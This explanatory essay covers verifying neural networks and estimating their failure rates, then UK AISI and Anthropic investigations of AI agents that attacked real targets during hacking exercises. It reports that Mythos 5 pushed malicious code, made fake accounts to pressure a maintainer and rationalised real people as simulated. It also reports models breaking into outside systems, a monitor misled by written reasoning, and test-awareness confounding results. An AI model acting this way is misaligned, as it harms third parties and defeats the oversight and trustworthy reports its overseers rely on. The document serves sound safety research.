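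This result covers only the easiest case. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the methods break down as networks get deeper, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. Training also makes the problem harder, even for ARC's 432-parameter network, because it creates patterns among the activations that a bell curve doesn't capture.

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists what the plan still needs. It needs a way to detect structure as training adds it to the weights and pass it on to the estimator. It also needs a way to handle real inputs. The random networks received random numbers from a known formula, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot, only a large collection of examples. Winer also wants a precise measure of good behaviour for the estimator to estimate.

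Even if all this worked, the result would be an estimate rather than a proof. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind ARC's result, contains proofs, but they bound the average error over many random networks, so the estimate for any one network could be far off.

The estimates also assume that things are independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. If the same unusual phrase in a prompt triggers all three conditions in the example, the chance of a disaster is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Winer writes that the method should break a model into "pieces that can't conspire against you", but a trained model might not meet this requirement. A worst-case proof would have allowed for the connection, but its bound would probably have been too loose to use.

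I still expect such an estimate to be useful where no proof is possible, provided people check it against cases where the failure rate is known. ARC has tested its own estimates this way on random networks, for both ordinary and moderately rare outputs.

### Saying what counts as an error

All these methods need a precise statement to prove or quantity to estimate. "Output the largest of four numbers" is easy to state precisely, and so are some rules about when an aircraft should turn. With photographs, researchers can't write down a formula for "contains a husky", so they usually prove instead that the label stays the same when the pixels change slightly. For the husky in the snow, a verifier could prove that the classifier outputs "wolf" for every slightly altered version of the picture, and the proof would be correct even though the label is wrong.

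Sometimes the proof depends on a second network. Ladner and colleagues describe one set of tasks in which a network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. To check the drawing, the researchers attach another network that estimates the distance, and the verifier compares this estimate with the request. If both networks make the same mistake, the proof succeeds even though the drawing is wrong.

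The safeNLP task applies verification to language. One of its classifiers is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, since EU law requires chatbots to disclose this. The researchers reworded each question in many ways, partly with a language model, and converted every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those lists and used verifiers to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside it. Such a proof would not guarantee compliance with the law, because the box may leave out rewordings that nobody thought of and include sentences with a different meaning.

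The classifier has only two possible answers. For a model that writes whole paragraphs, ARC imagines using a "catastrophe detector", perhaps a group of language models that investigate each output and mark it as catastrophic or not. The goal would then be to estimate how often the detector marks an output as catastrophic. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, and has separate plans for dealing with that.

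Most errors in language are less dramatic but no easier to define. To prove that a model never leaves an important warning out of a summary, someone would first have to write a rule for deciding which warnings are important in any document.

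## What can an investigation establish about a serious failure by an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Software feeds the result of each action back to the model, which chooses the next action. A run can involve thousands of actions, so someone investigating a harmful run has far more to examine than someone tracing a single wrong token.

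In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing whether models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off their developers' safeguards against hacking. In August, UK AISI reported that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed in June, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

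In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling this "a severe form of dishonesty". The maintainer did not accept the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic studied one run in depth and also looked at the other eight. The two groups discussed their findings during the investigations, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than if they had not.

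### Rerunning the decision with different facts

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it attacked them because it thought they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

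A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that an account was older than the exercise. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another model made up the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly whether going ahead would harm a real person.

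When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when given all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 reruns. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 reruns.

A mistake about who the maintainer was therefore can't fully explain the attack. Perhaps the model can recognise the harm when asked about it but often doesn't consider it while working on a task. Across the models that attacked, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The reruns began after Mythos 5 had chosen its plan, so they are better evidence about why it continued than about why it started.

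The result depended partly on what the researchers asked the models. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion would let it carry on with the task. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But many human programmers use such assistants. If the file is equally likely in a real project and a staged one, finding it shouldn't change the estimated chance that the project is staged. If the file were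 twice as likely in a staged project, an initial estimate of 20 percent should rise to 33 percent. Mythos 5 also sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was fake, although it really was 2026.

The researchers listed 15 bad arguments of this kind and found more of them in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. All the bad arguments they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This fits motivated reasoning, but it also means that a model that reaches that conclusion more often has more opportunities to use them. Better evidence comes from how Mythos 5's claims changed during its attack. It increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated, even though another model judged that the new evidence pointed against this in 18 of 25 runs and supported it in only one.

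### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had examined four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million, including transcripts from training runs and from many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

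The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. This suggests that such break-ins were very rare in Anthropic's records, but the rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves when it has the opportunity, because only about 2 percent of the transcripts showed even possible signs of internet access. In UK AISI's test, which combined real access with a difficult hacking task, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one run in five.

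The search may also have missed some cases. A search that detects only half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6 percent of the time. And the reasoning Claude reviews can mislead it. Anthropic tried another of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it was shown the model's written reasoning, which kept describing the environment as simulated, and about 50 percent when it wasn't.

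Even a perfect count wouldn't identify a cause, because it doesn't show what would have happened under other conditions. For that, Anthropic altered the transcripts of three incidents and had the models continue from them:

| Model | What it did | What changed its behaviour in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a company's database | A plain statement that it was on the real internet stopped it from publishing by the original route |
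| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its assigned target shut down | With permission to end the task, it always gave up within four turns of losing the target |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | A notice forbidding access cut the rate of action from 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to 0% |

The remaining incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outside system. Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth.

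These incidents had several conditions in common, including open internet access and tasks that the models couldn't finish as intended. Anthropic thinks none would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. That is probably true, but the open connection doesn't explain why one model acted and another didn't. When Anthropic reran the moment at which Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, Mythos 5 held back about 23 percent of the time. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 held back every time, so something about Mythos 5 itself also mattered.

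Whether an agent stops can also depend on chance. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic reran the next ten actions many times, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of reruns. The original stop is therefore weak evidence of caution. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about 68 percent of the time. If the chances were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

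### What Mythos 5 wrote and what its activations suggested

In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own statements. The model's written reasoning was still Anthropic's main evidence. For example, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong, then decided that it was probably in a simulation and carried on.

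To test whether this conclusion was reasonable, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79 percent of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model had clearly identified only 1 percent as such. This gap probably overstates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies about each result, while nobody had asked the original model. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt, which stated that there was no internet access.

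The reruns are more convincing. When the model was about to commit to its plan, adding more signs of a real internet made it more likely to acknowledge that its target might be real, which it did in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of reruns with or without those signs. After the plain statement described in the table, it never published the software by the original route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

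Mythos 5 had kept attacking in UK AISI's reruns despite equally direct statements. Where the information appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic's statement was in the latest result the model received, while UK AISI's were spread through a long summary. In another Anthropic test, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90 percent of the time when a reminder of what was in scope came last, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent actions outweigh earlier instructions.

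Anthropic could also look at activations. It used natural language autoencoders, the tool that helped trace Claude's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data. Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated at 234 points in its written reasoning. At 44 of these, or 19 percent, the tool's description of the activations suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic also used the T-lens, which compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often when the model was calling its environment simulated than in comparable text (11.6 percent of positions against 8.2 percent).

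Anthropic calls these results weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state. The tools can produce false descriptions, and a description of a web page as real may reflect the page's content rather than any doubt about the simulation. Anthropic also does not report editing these activations to see whether the behaviour changed. The behavioural reruns are therefore better evidence of what caused the attack than the activations are, although only the activations could reveal a doubt that the model never wrote down.

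| | UK AISI, on the attack in its own test | Anthropic, on the Mythos 5 incident in its September assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Transcript, written reasoning, direct questions, reruns with edited summaries, 100 simulated scenarios | The same kinds of evidence, plus activations and training records |
| Proposed causes | Motivated reasoning, and training that works less well during long tasks than in answers to questions | Biased reasoning and recklessness, which more alignment training might have reduced |
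| Confidence | Motivated reasoning is likely; the evidence for a cause in training is "relatively indirect" | Fairly confident about the behaviour; no definitive root cause |
| Left open | Whether the written reasoning is accurate, and how far the results apply outside hacking tasks | Whether the model's stated belief was genuine, and why Mythos 5 was worse than other models |

### Better training or better at spotting tests?

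XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because training improved them or because they had become better at noticing when they were being tested. UK AISI says it can't distinguish between these explanations. This is more cautious than the reported disagreement suggests, since UK AISI doesn't claim that awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

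Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. A low rate also doesn't necessarily show restraint. GPT-5.5 never delivered any code, but when it gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning.

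UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more of this behaviour in Astra than in earlier OpenAI models. In a comparison of eight models, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs. In 89 percent of runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

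The rates also depend on the simulation. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33 percent of runs, about a hundred times the rate at which it tried to deliver code in UK AISI's version. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, and the model running its simulation actively tried to provoke them. In every run where Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action, it had treated at least part of the situation as fake. The situation was in fact simulated, because investigators can't safely rerun an attack on real people.

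The best evidence about training's role comes from Anthropic's records. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task could not be done. It released another version trained without them, partly because employees found that version much more usable, and now calls removing the exercises a mistake. Anthropic later compared versions trained from the same half-trained model, scoring them for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The half-trained model averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1, and a version trained with more of these exercises scored 2.8.

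This is evidence that training was a cause, since both versions had the same starting point. But Anthropic measured the scores in simulated tests, and exercises built around impossible tasks may also have taught the model to recognise such tests. The rewards for the released version had also been changed to penalise unnecessary questions to the user.

Telling Mythos 5 that it is in an alignment test could help separate the explanations. If it attacks just as often, awareness of being tested probably isn't enough to explain why later models behave better. If it stops, awareness could explain the improvement, but training might still have contributed.

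Researchers could test this more directly by reducing the newer models' awareness of being tested, as researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting a direction associated with recognising tests. If the same edit made Mythos 5.1 attack nearly as often as Mythos 5, awareness would be the better explanation. Training would be the better explanation if the rate stayed low and other checks confirmed that the edit had removed the awareness. The researchers would also need to subtract random directions as a control.

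### Evidence that the developer holds

UK AISI could not run that test because it had no access to the model's activations. It had more access than most outsiders, including the models' full written reasoning, which Järviniemi and colleagues say was crucial to understanding the incident. But they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, so they could only suggest that training had favoured finishing tasks over weighing evidence.

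Even with the training records, Anthropic found no definitive root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2 to 3 percent of Mythos 5's training runs. In about 0.025 percent of runs, the model correctly said that its surroundings were simulated and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour. Neither pattern became more common as training went on, so Anthropic thinks the rewards didn't directly encourage them. That is reasonable, but a model can also pick up a habit from other behaviour that was rewarded. Anthropic suspects that some models are more willing than others to break out of their assigned environment mainly because they learned to exploit flawed training tasks.

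Access can also change between models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give UK AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, although the institute later included that model in its investigation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has agreed with Anthropic to independently investigate the four incidents in the September assessment for an initial eight weeks. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. UK AISI's report and Anthropic's September assessment include no findings by METR, so their evidence comes from the organisation that ran the test and the company that made the model.

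Järviniemi and colleagues list similar incidents in which models from other developers (OpenAI, Meta and Google) also attacked real targets. In one, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research published a brief independent investigation of that incident in August.

Even a developer with full access can overlook a problem until it causes an incident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company didn't know about. It listed as limitations that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed, and that misalignment appearing only in some situations might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. In September, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It had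 never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of being real.
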